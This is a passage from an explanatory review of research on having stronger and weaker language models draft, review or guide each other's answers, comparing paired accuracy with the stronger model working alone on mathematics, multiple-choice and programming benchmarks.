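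This is partly because a wide gap puts more of the stronger model's right answers at risk. In pairs at least 14 points apart, 30% of the questions were ones that only the stronger model could solve, compared with 14% in closer pairs. Stronger reviewers kept 60% of these answers in the wide-gap pairs and only 33% in the closer ones. Even so, they lost more in total when the gap was wide, roughly 12% of all questions compared with 9%.

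Weaker reviewers also did more harm when the gap was wide. They made the drafts significantly worse in 10 of the 13 combinations with a gap of 14 points or more, and in 12 of the other 35. In one programming pair, Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 12 points.

### Headroom is largest between close models

The weaker models did have something to offer. All 48 pairs had some headroom, 7.5 points on average.

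Headroom is linked to the gap by simple arithmetic. Let h be the headroom, the share of questions that only the weaker model solves. The stronger model is ahead by the gap, so the share that only it solves must be h plus the gap. Adding the two shares gives the disagreement, the share of questions that exactly one model solves:

disagreement = gap + 2h, so h = (disagreement − gap) / 2.

For a given amount of disagreement, a wider gap between two models leaves less headroom. In these pairs, disagreement did not grow fast enough with the gap to make up for this, so close pairs usually had the most to gain from a second opinion. In mathematics, two Llama models 1.3 points apart had 10.4 points of headroom, while Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, 39.6 points apart, had 1.2. But Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, only 4.5 points apart, had just 4.2 points of headroom because each already solved more than 80% of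 the problems.

Most of the 7.5 points of headroom were lost in review, because the reviewer replaced its own independent answer with one influenced by the draft. Zhang and Shrestha calculated that a perfect choice between the draft and the reviewed answer would have beaten the stronger model by only 0.6 points when the stronger model reviewed, and by 2.8 points when the weaker one did. Among pairs with the same gap, those with more headroom did not do detectably better.

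### Where the points come from

Sorting the questions by which model solves them alone shows where review gains or loses correct answers. The figures below are percentages of all questions, averaged over the four domains.

| Solved alone by | Stronger reviews: ends right | Stronger reviews: ends wrong | Weaker reviews: ends right | Weaker reviews: ends wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 40.4 | 1.9 | 40.4 | 1.9 |
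| Only the drafter | 5.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| Only the reviewer | 8.4 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| Neither model | 2.9 | 29.1 | 1.4 | 30.6 |

When the stronger model reviewed, the average gain over the drafter was 7.6 points. It has three parts:

- **+8.4 points** from questions that only the reviewer could solve alone
- **−1.8 points** from questions that only the drafter could solve and the reviewer spoiled
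- **+0.9 points** from questions on which both models were right alone or both were wrong

The parts add up to 7.5 because of rounding. The 8.4 points are capability transfer, since the reviewer answers all of those questions correctly without a draft. Only the 0.9 points include answers that neither model had found, and any second attempt might have produced some of those. When the weaker model reviewed, the corresponding parts were +1.4, −2.5 and −0.5, for a loss of 1.6 points.

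The same table shows that the weaker model's drafts helped the stronger reviewer fairly often but misled it more often. On 8.7% of the questions (5.8 + 2.9), the stronger model was wrong alone but right with a draft. It kept about three quarters of the right answers that only the drafter had. But it also got wrong 11.7% of the questions (9.8 + 1.9) that it had solved alone. Most of these losses came from questions like the prime-counting problem, which Qwen3-8B solved alone but got wrong when it followed Llama's mistake.

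The repair view does not explain the few successes. Eight of the nine had a weaker model reviewing a stronger one, usually with a small gap between them. Of the 26 such combinations with a gap below 8 points, seven beat the stronger model, seven did significantly worse, and 12 showed no clear difference.

The seven successful combinations differed from the seven harmful ones in how often they kept correct drafts. On questions that only the drafter could solve, the final answer stayed right 92% of the time in the successful combinations and 72% in the harmful ones. The successful reviewers didn't contribute more of their own right answers. On questions that only the reviewer could solve, the final answer was right 23% of the time in the successful combinations and 25% in the harmful ones. The successful combinations had slightly more headroom, 8.7 points against 7.4, but the difference wasn't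 significant. Bui and Mai's two equally accurate reviewers also differed in how they treated correct drafts, and the better one did better because it turned fewer of them wrong.

### The same comparison in other designs

If following the draft were the only problem, two models that never saw each other's work should do better. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested such a design on 150 competition mathematics questions. A base model answered each question 16 times, and its most common answer stood unless enough of a helper model's eight attempts agreed on a different one. All three models tested reason at length before answering. With 16 attempts per question and no helper, R1-8B scored 69.6%, gpt-oss-20b 81.3% and Qwen3-30B 84.2%.

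R1-8B alone scored 14.7 points below Qwen3-30B. With Qwen3-30B as helper and a threshold of five matching attempts, it gained 14.0 points, so the pair finished 0.7 points behind Qwen3-30B alone, a difference well within chance. With gpt-oss-20b as helper, R1-8B gained 7.1 points and finished 4.7 points behind the helper. The most promising pair was gpt-oss-20b corrected by Qwen3-30B, which finished 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone. But the confidence interval ran from −0.7 to +4.4, so this difference could also be due to chance.

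Anchoring can't explain these results, because the helper never read the base model's answers. Some of the shortfall comes from the rule, which kept the weaker model's answer whenever the stronger model's attempts were too divided to reach the threshold, even if the stronger model's most common answer was right. The experiment shows that this way of combining answers adds little, but a better rule might do more. Zhang and Shrestha's own selector, for instance, beat the stronger model by a small margin.

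*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) also concludes that, for multiple-choice questions, most of the gain is consistent with the stronger model solving the question again, and that giving that model the question directly can work better than having it revise a weak draft.

The same confusion can arise when researchers count the errors that reviewers detect. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude, the model that had written the documents and programs. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using two different models, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song also could not verify the records of the Claude reviews, which weakens the comparison.

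### Would stronger models do better?

The most obvious objection is that Zhang and Shrestha didn't test the most capable closed commercial models. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters, and a more capable reviewer might be better at using a good draft without following a bad one.

The experiment by Xiang and colleagues tests this view most directly. Opus gained nothing from GPT-5.5's drafts, but the sample of 116 problems is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

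Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, applied the same standard to discussions between closed models. They formed teams of four from models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Each team discussed 100 questions per benchmark for four rounds and then voted.

| Benchmark | Team | Best single model | Perfect choice among the four |
|---|---|---|---|
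| MMLU-Pro | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The teams did not beat their best member on any of the five benchmarks. Pappu and colleagues report losses of 6.3% to 41.1% relative to a perfect choice among the members' answers. Compared with the best single model, the loss was large only on MATH-500. On the other benchmarks it was two points or less, which is one or two questions out of 100.

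The teams could have scored much higher, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, where choosing perfectly among the models would have added 18.5 points to the best model's score. They achieved some of this gain when the researchers told each team which member was strongest on each question. Their score rose to 36% on that benchmark and to 60% on SimpleQA, both well above the best single model. But the researchers worked out which model was strongest from the correct answers, so this information would not be available outside an experiment. A four-way discussion also differs from one model reviewing another's draft, so these results support Zhang and Shrestha's argument only indirectly.

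There is some reason to expect less room for improvement when both models are among the most capable. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which models' mistakes became more alike as their ability grew. In one collection of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. If two models fail on the same questions, neither can correct the other. However, this research compared models' independent answers, and a reviewer might still spot a mistake in another model's draft that it would have made itself.

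### Thinking mode and tests

Zhang and Shrestha ran almost all their experiments with thinking turned off, though people generally turn it on for hard problems. A reviewer that reasons at length might check a draft more carefully. They tested Qwen3-8B as a reviewer with thinking on, using 500 mathematics problems. Thinking raised its solo score from 414 to 482 correct answers, but reviewing a draft still lowered its accuracy, by 2.8 percentage points with drafts from Llama-3.1-8B and by 3.0 with drafts from Qwen3-32B. Both drafters worked without thinking and were less accurate than Qwen3-8B with thinking on.

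In another test, three Qwen3 models with thinking on served as both drafter and reviewer. All six combinations scored within one point of the stronger model alone. Each model already solved 96% to 98% of the problems by itself, so a reviewer could add almost nothing. Harder problems would better test whether a reviewer helps.

The size of the thinking effect also weakens an apparent counterexample, in which Miller's pair beat a generalist by 3.7 points. The generalist had thinking on only when it reviewed. Thinking added 13.6 points to Qwen3-8B's score in mathematics, and even a much smaller effect on programming would erase the pair's lead.

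Another objection is that real reviewers can often run the code. Xiang and colleagues expect that their read-only set-up understates what a reviewer with tools could do. Test results can raise accuracy beyond what either model reaches by reading, but a fair comparison would give the stronger model the same tests when it works alone, so that the second model is not credited with gains that come from running code. Ma and Zhang show that running programs can help without a second model. They had each base model write eight programs per question and replaced its majority answer when at least six programs agreed on another. This corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and spoiled none.

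### What counts as transfer

Zhang and Shrestha count a fix as transfer whenever the reviewer can solve the question alone, even if it found the answer by checking the draft line by line. Because of this limit, which they acknowledge, the 8.4 points don't show that reviewers ignored the drafts and solved the questions again. The distinction matters to researchers who want to know whether models can check each other's work. It doesn't affect the choice between a review and a single call to the stronger model, because the single call would have produced those right answers too.

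The definition also relies on one solo attempt per question. A model that would solve a problem half the time counts as able or unable to solve it depending on that one attempt, so some fixes probably belong in a different row of the table. This affects the gain over the stronger model less. If drafts made a reviewer more likely to solve difficult questions, without doing as much harm on others, its total score would rise above its solo score whichever rows the questions fell into.

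The argument also assumes that the stronger model is available to do the task itself. Sometimes the draft already exists, or a company has committed to a particular coding agent and can only choose the reviewer. In those cases, the gain over the drafter is the right measure, because the reviewer's purpose is capability transfer.

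## The view that a draft's value depends on the task and on who wrote it

A reviewer may score differently than it does alone because it reads another model's ideas, follows a different instruction, or starts from something already in the form of an answer. Comparing the two scores shows whether the review helped, but not which of these made the difference. Ning and colleagues designed an experiment to separate them. They conclude that a weaker model's draft makes almost no difference to a strong reviewer on multiple-choice questions and harms its programming results, while a stronger model's draft can help a weak reviewer with both.

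### Four conditions and a sum

The experiment measures accuracy on the same questions under four conditions.

| Condition | Who answers | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Drafter | The question |
| x₂ | Reviewer | The question and the drafter's real draft |
| x₃ | Reviewer | The question |
| x₄ | Reviewer | The question and a null draft |

A null draft is a placeholder that looks like an answer but contains nothing about the question. The reviewer gets the same instruction to look for errors and return its own best version whether the draft is null or real. Without a draft, it gets the drafter's instruction, which is simply to answer.

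The gain from adding a reviewer is x₂ − x₁. Going from x₁ to x₂ by way of x₃ and x₄ divides that gain into three parts:

x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

total gain = re-solving + scaffold + content

Re-solving is the difference between the two models' solo scores, which is the gain that would remain if the reviewer ignored every draft and solved the questions itself. Scaffold is the effect of adding the review instruction and an empty answer form to the bare question. Content is the effect of replacing the empty form with the drafter's real answer, so it is the only part that depends on what the drafter wrote.

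The sum balances whatever the models do, because x₃ and x₄ cancel. A large re-solving term, like a large amount of capability transfer, therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer ignored the drafts. The scaffold term also combines two changes, the new instruction and the empty form, which Ning and colleagues did not test separately.

When the stronger model reviews, the effect of re-solving equals the capability gap between the two models, and the scaffold and content effects add up to the gain over the stronger model alone. Zhang and Shrestha measured that gain as a single number. A comparison with a null draft can show how much of it depends on what the drafter wrote.

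### What a null draft looks like

On multiple-choice questions, every answer needed three lines: a short reason for the chosen option, a short reason against the most plausible alternative, and the letter. The null draft follows this format. Its first reason is that the answer "considers several possibilities but does not address the current question", and its second is that the reasoning is generic. A fixed formula sets the letter, from A to D, independently of the right answer.

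For a programming problem that asks for a function called `count_pairs`, the null draft would be:

```
def count_pairs(*args, **kwargs):
    # placeholder implementation
    # structure only; not related to the current task
    pass
```

The null draft is a valid Python function that accepts any input and does nothing. Ning and colleagues copied the function's name from the problem because a wrong name might have misled the reviewer. When the program had to read input and print a result, they instead used a main function that did neither. They decided against using real answers to other questions as placeholders because those might have contained something useful.

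The multiple-choice version is not quite neutral. On a question with four options, the letter it gives is wrong about three times in four, so a reviewer that tends to agree with what it reads would score lower.

### The models and the questions

Ning and colleagues tested two pairs of commercial models, each with a weaker model listed first: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with GPT-5-mini, and GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash. Each model served as drafter and as reviewer for the other on 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond, 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 1,054 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They did not tell the reviewer which model had written the draft.

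The models ran at their default settings, so a model could answer the same question differently on different runs. The effect of this variation on scores can be roughly estimated because each model answered each set of questions alone twice, once as the drafter and once as the reviewer without a draft. Its two scores never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points, so differences of that size in the results mean little.

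How Ning and colleagues graded the programs is less clear. They write that they used all the "public" test cases. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes a few example tests in each problem statement and grades programs on tests the model has not seen. If "public" refers to the visible examples, a wrong program could pass, which would raise the scores in every condition and hide some of the errors that reviewers left in place.

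### A strong reviewer and multiple-choice questions

GPT-4o-mini answered 66 of the 198 GPQA questions correctly (33.3%). After Gemini Flash had reviewed its answers, 173 were right (87.4%), which looks like an impressive repair. But Gemini Flash got 178 right when it worked alone and 179 with a null draft. In numbers of questions, the sum is

66 + 112 + 1 − 6 = 173.

In percentage points, re-solving contributed +56.6, scaffold +0.5 and content −3.0. The pair finished five questions behind Gemini Flash working alone.

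| Questions | Drafter → reviewer | Drafter alone | Reviewer alone | Null draft | Real draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 61.6% | 76.3% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| GPQA | GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | 33.3% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 12.6% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | 11.3% | 41.7% | 39.9% | 37.5% |

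Re-solving accounts for most of the gain in every row. The scaffold effect ranges from −1.8 to +0.9 points and the content effect from −3.0 to +4.5, and none of these effects is statistically significant. The solo scores also look normal. Gemini Flash's 89.9% on GPQA is close to the 90.4% Google reported in its announcement, *Gemini 3 Flash*.

The small differences that remain fit Zhang and Shrestha's finding that review does worse as the capability gap widens. GPT-5-mini, which was 5 to 15 points more accurate than its drafter, did slightly better with the drafts than alone. Gemini Flash, which was 30 to 57 points more accurate than its drafter, did slightly worse with them. Its 4.2-point loss on Humanity's Last Exam fell just short of statistical significance.

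Ning and colleagues also published how many questions had each combination of right and wrong answers across the four conditions, which shows how many wrong drafts each model fixed and how many right ones it broke. On GPQA, Gemini Flash fixed 110 of 132 wrong drafts and broke 3 of 66 right ones. GPT-5-mini did far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, where it fixed 71 of 394 wrong drafts and broke 37 of 57 right ones. On 34 of those 37 questions, it was also wrong when it worked alone and when it had a null draft, so it seems to have replaced a right answer with the wrong one it would have given anyway. Ning and colleagues describe the same behaviour in their examples.

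Drafts can influence individual answers even when the average content effect is near zero. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini did better with the real draft than with the null draft on 44 questions and worse on 36. Some of these differences arise only because the model's answers vary between runs. But on questions where the draft was right, GPT-5-mini did better on 11 and worse on only 2, so it probably did benefit from the right drafts, though there were very few of them.

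### A strong reviewer and programs

In programming, the largest part of the gain was scaffold, and the content effect was clearly negative.

| Drafter → reviewer | Drafter alone | Reviewer alone | Null draft | Real draft | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 50.6% | 61.1% | 87.0% | 83.9% | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | 28.5% | 43.1% | 86.0% | 78.1% | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

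Gemini Flash solved 43.1% of the problems when it had to write a program and 86.0% when it had to improve a function that did nothing. Ning and colleagues suggest that the empty function turns the task from free writing into repair. The model fills in the missing parts, works out how the program reads its input and prints its result, and returns a complete program that will run.

To check whether the function's name gave the reviewer a useful hint, they replaced it with a generic placeholder, `solution`. The scores were 86.4% for GPT-5-mini and 85.1% for Gemini Flash, each within a point of the original result. The name therefore explains little or none of the gain.

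The effect is still surprisingly large for a few lines of empty code, and it may come from solo scores that are too low, since Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) gives 86.6% for GPT-5-mini and 85.6% for Gemini Flash working alone. The content effect is more reliable because it is the difference between two conditions with the same review instruction, so an error in the solo score would not change it.

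Both reviewers did worse with a real draft than with a null draft (an empty function). GPT-5-mini solved 43 problems only with the real draft and 76 only with the null draft (p = 0.003). For Gemini Flash, the figures were 44 and 127 (p < 0.001).

Nearly all of this harm came from wrong drafts. When Flash Lite's program was wrong, GPT-5-mini solved 31 problems only with the real draft and 66 only with the null draft. When the program was correct, the figures were 12 and 10. Correct drafts couldn't help much because GPT-5-mini solved 514 of those 533 problems with the null draft.

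Most of the damage came from missed fixes. GPT-5-mini broke 17 of the 533 correct programs and fixed 368 of the 521 wrong ones. Gemini Flash broke 4 of 300 and fixed 527 of 754. But some wrong programs kept the reviewer from solving problems that it could solve from an empty function. Ning and colleagues call this artifact-level anchoring, meaning that the reviewer stays within the structure of the program it is given.

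For GPT-5-mini, they also divided the problems by difficulty.

| Difficulty | Problems | Drafter alone | Null draft | Real draft | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 322 | 69.3% | 94.7% | 94.1% | −0.6 |
| Medium | 382 | 47.1% | 89.5% | 86.1% | −3.4 |
| Hard | 350 | 37.1% | 77.1% | 72.0% | −5.1 |

The harm grows with difficulty. This must be partly because more of the drafts were wrong on the hard problems (63%) than on the easy ones (31%). But that share only doubled, while the harm increased about eightfold. Failed programs for hard problems may also have deeper faults, which would help explain the difference. The losses were only 2, 13 and 18 problems, so the exact steepness of the trend is uncertain.

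The contrast with multiple-choice questions is also weaker than it looks from the significance tests. GPT-4o-mini's drafts lowered Gemini Flash's score on GPQA by 3.0 points, and Flash Lite's drafts lowered GPT-5-mini's score on LiveCodeBench by 3.1 points. Only the LiveCodeBench loss is significant, but LiveCodeBench has more than five times as many questions. The 7.9-point loss is better evidence that programs are different, because the same two models lost 3.0 and 2.4 points on the multiple-choice sets.

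### Small models and their own failed programs

Experiments with a single model also suggest that a bad program can be worse than none. In these experiments, a small model that has failed a problem tries again, seeing either the problem and its failed program or the problem alone.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) allowed up to eight retries on MBPP+, a set of simple Python tasks. A Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% when it started afresh each time and 68.8% when it was shown its last program and told that the program was incorrect. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 82.0% and 80.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the model correct solutions to other tasks made no measurable difference, so the harm from seeing the failed program didn't come simply from having more code in the prompt.

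The penalty was largest for the models with the worst first attempts. A DeepSeek model that solved 20.1% of the tasks on its first attempt lost 13.8 points when it saw its own failures, while the Qwen model that first solved 70.9% lost 1.9 points. Across six configurations, first-attempt accuracy strongly predicted the penalty (r = 0.96). Verma attributes this to models committing themselves to the program they see, which does more harm when the program is worse.

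This agrees with Ning and colleagues' results, in which GPT-4o-mini's drafts were worse than Flash Lite's and did more harm. But in Verma's experiment each model reread its own program. Worse drafts were therefore always read by less able models, and either the draft or the reader could have caused the larger penalty.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used even smaller models and only tasks they had failed eight times. Out of 290 such cases, fresh attempts solved 26, and attempts with the failed program in view solved 8. Adding facts from running the program, such as what it had returned, raised the number from 8 to 26, while adding generic comments in the same format raised it only to 11. The facts made up for the harm done by showing the failed program, but the result was no better than starting again.

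### When the stronger model drafts

Ning and colleagues then swapped the roles. The re-solving term becomes negative in this order, because the reviewer is now the less accurate model.

| Questions | Drafter → reviewer | Drafter alone | Reviewer alone | Null draft | Real draft | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5-mini → Flash Lite | 77.3% | 62.6% | 57.6% | 72.2% | +14.6 |
| GPQA | Gemini Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 89.9% | 34.3% | 30.8% | 57.6% | +26.8 |
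| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5-mini → Flash Lite | 18.0% | 14.2% | 13.5% | 16.4% | +2.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 22.0% | +12.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5-mini → Flash Lite | 59.5% | 52.2% | 61.4% | 64.6% | +3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 43.7% | 28.2% | 26.5% | 51.6% | +25.1 |

The content effect is positive in every row and significant in all but the row for GPT-5-mini's drafts on Humanity's Last Exam. Weak reviewers clearly benefited from strong drafts. On GPQA, the content effect is somewhat larger than the actual benefit, because both reviewers scored lower with a null draft than with no draft. Compared with working alone, Flash Lite gained 9.6 points from GPT-5-mini's drafts, and GPT-4o-mini gained 23.2 points from Gemini Flash's.

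On multiple-choice questions, though, the review lowered accuracy. The two pairs scored 5.1 and 32.3 points below the strong drafter alone on GPQA. Gemini Flash gave GPT-4o-mini 178 right answers out of 198, and only 114 were right after the review, so GPT-4o-mini must have changed at least 64 right answers to wrong ones.

In programming, the two pairs of a strong drafter and a weaker reviewer scored 5.1 and 7.9 points higher than the drafter alone. This is a success for the weaker reviewers if the drafters' solo scores are not too low. Flash Lite gained 9.2 points from the review instruction and empty form alone, while GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from them.

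Ning and colleagues think that drafts have to reach a certain quality before they're useful. They attribute the one weak result to GPT-5-mini's drafts on Humanity's Last Exam, which were only 18.0% right and so gave Flash Lite little to use. But accuracy cannot be the only factor. Gemini Flash's programs were right 43.7% of the time and helped GPT-4o-mini a great deal. Flash Lite's programs were right more often, 50.6% of the time, yet they made GPT-5-mini do worse.

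A draft's value seems to depend on how good it is compared with what the reviewer could do without it. GPT-4o-mini solved 26.5% of the programming problems with a null draft, and GPT-5-mini solved 87.0%. The content effect was positive in eight of the twelve combinations of models, order and test, and negative in the other four. In each of those four, the drafter's solo accuracy was at least 28 points below the reviewer's accuracy with a null draft.

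In all six comparisons, final answers were still more accurate when the stronger model reviewed rather than drafted, by 3.8 to 29.8 points. A strong draft is more useful to a reviewer than a weak draft, but a weak reviewer uses it less well.

### Why programs might be different

Ning and colleagues think that the difference between the two kinds of task lies in the form of the answer. A multiple-choice answer is a letter with a couple of reasons. A strong reviewer can discard all of it and choose another letter without having to make the new answer fit the old one.

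It is much harder to discard part of a program, because later lines depend on earlier choices about how to read the input, which functions to define and how to store the data. A reviewer that keeps those choices has to work around them. In one example from Ning and colleagues, the reviewer kept the weak draft's fragile way of reading the input and produced a program that failed, although it could in principle have solved the problem alone. They also attribute the null draft's benefit to this dependence on structure, since an empty function gives the reviewer a frame to complete without any bad choices in it.

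They present this as a hypothesis, based on examples and the contrast between the benchmarks. They did not test it directly by varying the form of the answer while keeping the problem the same. The review instructions also differed between tasks. The one for multiple-choice questions asked for the reviewer's own best answer, while the one for programs asked for "a corrected and improved version", which may have encouraged the reviewer to edit the draft.

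These multiple-choice questions also don't represent structured reasoning well, because they test specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, and the models had to give their reasons in two short lines. A full solution to a mathematics problem is more like a program, because each step depends on the ones before it. If the hypothesis is right, weak drafts should also do harm in mathematics, and Zhang and Shrestha found reviewers following wrong drafts there.

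### Advice for each type of task

Ning and colleagues recommend sending reasoning questions with a limited set of answers directly to the stronger model, but keeping a second stage for programming because of the scaffold effect. They also suggest running the same controls wherever one model or agent passes its output to another. A developer can replace that output with an empty version, then remove it, and check whether the final result gets worse.

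The programming advice needs a qualification, because the scaffold doesn't require a drafter. The highest scores on LiveCodeBench, 87.0% and 86.0%, came from a single strong model and a few lines of fixed text. When a weaker model filled in those lines, the scores fell to 83.9% and 78.1%. When the strong model wrote the draft and the weaker one reviewed it, the scores were only 64.6% and 51.6%.

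## The view that the stronger model should lead and the weaker one follow or judge

In Ning and colleagues' experiment, weak reviewers benefited from strong drafts but also turned many right answers into wrong ones. One response is to let the stronger model go first and give the weaker one a smaller job than rewriting. The weaker model can follow, by finishing work the stronger one has begun, or judge, by accepting or rejecting the stronger model's answer without replacing it.

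### A strong first attempt at fixing bugs

*An Empirical Study on Strong-Weak Model Collaboration for Repo-level Code Generation* (Gandhi, Naik and colleagues, 2025) compares many ways of dividing work between a strong and a weak model. The models try to resolve 300 reported problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench that covers 11 Python projects. A search tool finds up to five relevant files, then a model reads them and writes a set of edits to the code, called a patch. If the patch isn't in a valid format, the model tries again, up to ten times. Only the benchmark's tests, run at the end, check whether the patch is correct.

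These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini as the strong model and GPT-4o-mini as the weak one.

| Arrangement | How it works | Resolved | Cost for all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini alone | Retries until the format is valid | 33.7% | $46.22 |
| Strong first | o3-mini writes one patch, and GPT-4o-mini revises it until the format is valid | 30.0% | $24.92 |
| o3-mini, one attempt | No retries | 26.3% | $21.28 |
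| Plan | o3-mini plans the fix, and GPT-4o-mini writes it | 22.7% | $24.18 |
| Weak router | GPT-4o-mini decides which model gets each problem | 22.7% | $16.76 |
| Prompt reduction | GPT-4o-mini cuts irrelevant code, and o3-mini writes the patch | 20.3% | $42.54 |
| Strong router | o3-mini decides which model gets each problem | 18.7% | $36.58 |
| Questions and answers | o3-mini explains the problem in a list of questions and answers, and GPT-4o-mini writes the patch | 18.0% | $25.70 |
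| Weak first | GPT-4o-mini tries, and o3-mini makes one attempt if no patch has a valid format | 16.3% | $5.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | Retries until the format is valid | 15.3% | $4.53 |
| Repeated sampling | GPT-4o-mini writes many patches, and a vote or similar rule picks one | 14.0–16.0% | $44–49 |
| Background notes | GPT-4o-mini also reads general information about the project | 12.7–16.3% | $4–5 |
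| Worked examples | GPT-4o-mini also reads earlier problems and patches | 12.0–15.0% | $5–7 |

Strong-first resolved nearly twice as many problems as weak-first, 90 against 49. This is little evidence of which model should draft and which should review, because neither arrangement includes a review. In strong-first, GPT-4o-mini revises o3-mini's patch only when the patch has the wrong format, which happened with 31% of first attempts, or 93 problems. These revisions raised the number of resolved problems from 79 to 90. When o3-mini did its own retries, it resolved 101, but those retries cost almost seven times as much.

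In weak-first, o3-mini takes over only if GPT-4o-mini never produces a valid patch. GPT-4o-mini usually got the format right, so o3-mini worked on only about 8% of the problems. Weak-first did better with a worse drafter, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which resolved 4.7% of the problems alone. With that drafter, weak-first resolved 19.3%, because Qwen failed at the format so often that o3-mini took over on 62% of the problems. A rule that detected wrong patches instead of badly formatted ones might make weak-first much more accurate.

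A plan from o3-mini helped GPT-4o-mini, unlike the plans in Miller's experiment. But a single attempt by o3-mini resolved more problems and cost less than having it plan for GPT-4o-mini.

In all six pairs that Gandhi and colleagues tested, strong-first resolved fewer problems than the strong model alone, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. The best shared arrangement in the study, strong-first with o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, resolved 41.7% of problems, while o4-mini alone resolved 45.3%. The gap was smallest when Qwen2.5-Coder-32B finished o3-mini's patches. That pair resolved 99 problems, compared with 101 for o3-mini alone, at 60% of the cost.

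More capable finishers helped more. Compared with a single attempt by o3-mini, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model added nothing, the 14-billion version added 3.3 points and the 32-billion version added 6.7. Leading with the strong model therefore saved money on retries but did not raise accuracy above what the strong model could reach alone. Switching to the newer o4-mini was better value than any of these combinations. One attempt by o4-mini resolved 38.0%, more than any arrangement with o3-mini, at about half the cost of o3-mini alone.

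### Short notes from a large model

A strong model can also stop well before it has written a solution. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem*, had a large model write short notes for a small one, which then did the rest of the reasoning:

1. The large model writes brief notes on the goal, a plan, the relevant knowledge and the first steps of the working.
2. The small model reads the problem and the notes. A classifier measures how predictable the small model finds this text and how uncertain it is about each next token. From these measurements, it estimates whether the small model will now answer correctly.
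3. If the estimate is high enough, the small model writes the full solution. If not, the large model adds more detail. The three stages have budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 tokens.
4. If no stage passes, the small model uses whichever notes received the highest estimate, or none at all.

The main experiments paired two DeepSeek reasoning models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Cost is in trillions of arithmetic operations per problem.

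| Arrangement | MATH | Cost on MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 77.1% | 38 | 65.2% |
| With 100-token notes | 78.7% | 45 | 73.2% |
| With 500-token notes | 80.4% | 72 | 79.3% |
| With 1,000-token notes | 83.2% | 105 | 83.5% |
| Tandem (length chosen for each problem) | 83.5% | 100 | 85.4% |
| Large model alone | 80.9% | 168 | 89.0% |

In mathematics, the pair beat the large model by 2.6 points while using 59% as much computation. In programming, the pair solved 140 problems, compared with 146 for the large model.

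The mathematics result is the only one so far in which a strong leader and a weak follower clearly beat the leader alone, but the large model's solo score may be too low. When Fu and colleagues cut off the large model's reasoning at a fixed number of tokens, it scored 82.2%, so half of the pair's advantage did not require a second model. Other solo scores in the study also look low. Qwen3-8B scored 60.9% on MATH with thinking on, whereas in Zhang and Shrestha's experiment it solved 96% of 500 competition problems. Fu and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions. If so, notes that helped a model finish sooner would have raised its score without improving its reasoning.

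The difference between mathematics and code could also come from the capability gap between the models. The large model was ahead of the small one by 4 points on MATH and 24 points on HumanEval, so the notes had a much larger gap to close in programming. Fu and colleagues also trained the classifier only on mathematics.

The following model must be capable enough to use the notes. On the counting and probability problems in MATH, long notes from the 32-billion-parameter model raised a 7-billion model's accuracy from 75.9% to 82.5%, slightly above the large model's 82.1%. A 1.5-billion model rose from 59.9% to only 67.1%. A 14-billion model barely improved, from 80.0% to 80.4%, perhaps because the notes contained little that it could not have worked out itself.

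### Guidance that a weak solver cannot use

Wang and colleagues report that a weak solver can do worse with guidance from a strong model than with guidance from a copy of itself. In mathematics and programming, a guide wrote an outline and a solver completed it. In the third task, vehicle routing, one model proposed short routes for trucks with limited capacity to visit a set of customers, and the other criticised them. The score measured how close the routes came to the best possible ones.

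| Guide | Solver | GSM8K (50 problems) | MBPP (50 problems) | Routing (20 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 74% | 74% | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 84% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | small Qwen | 46% | 20% | 66.8% |
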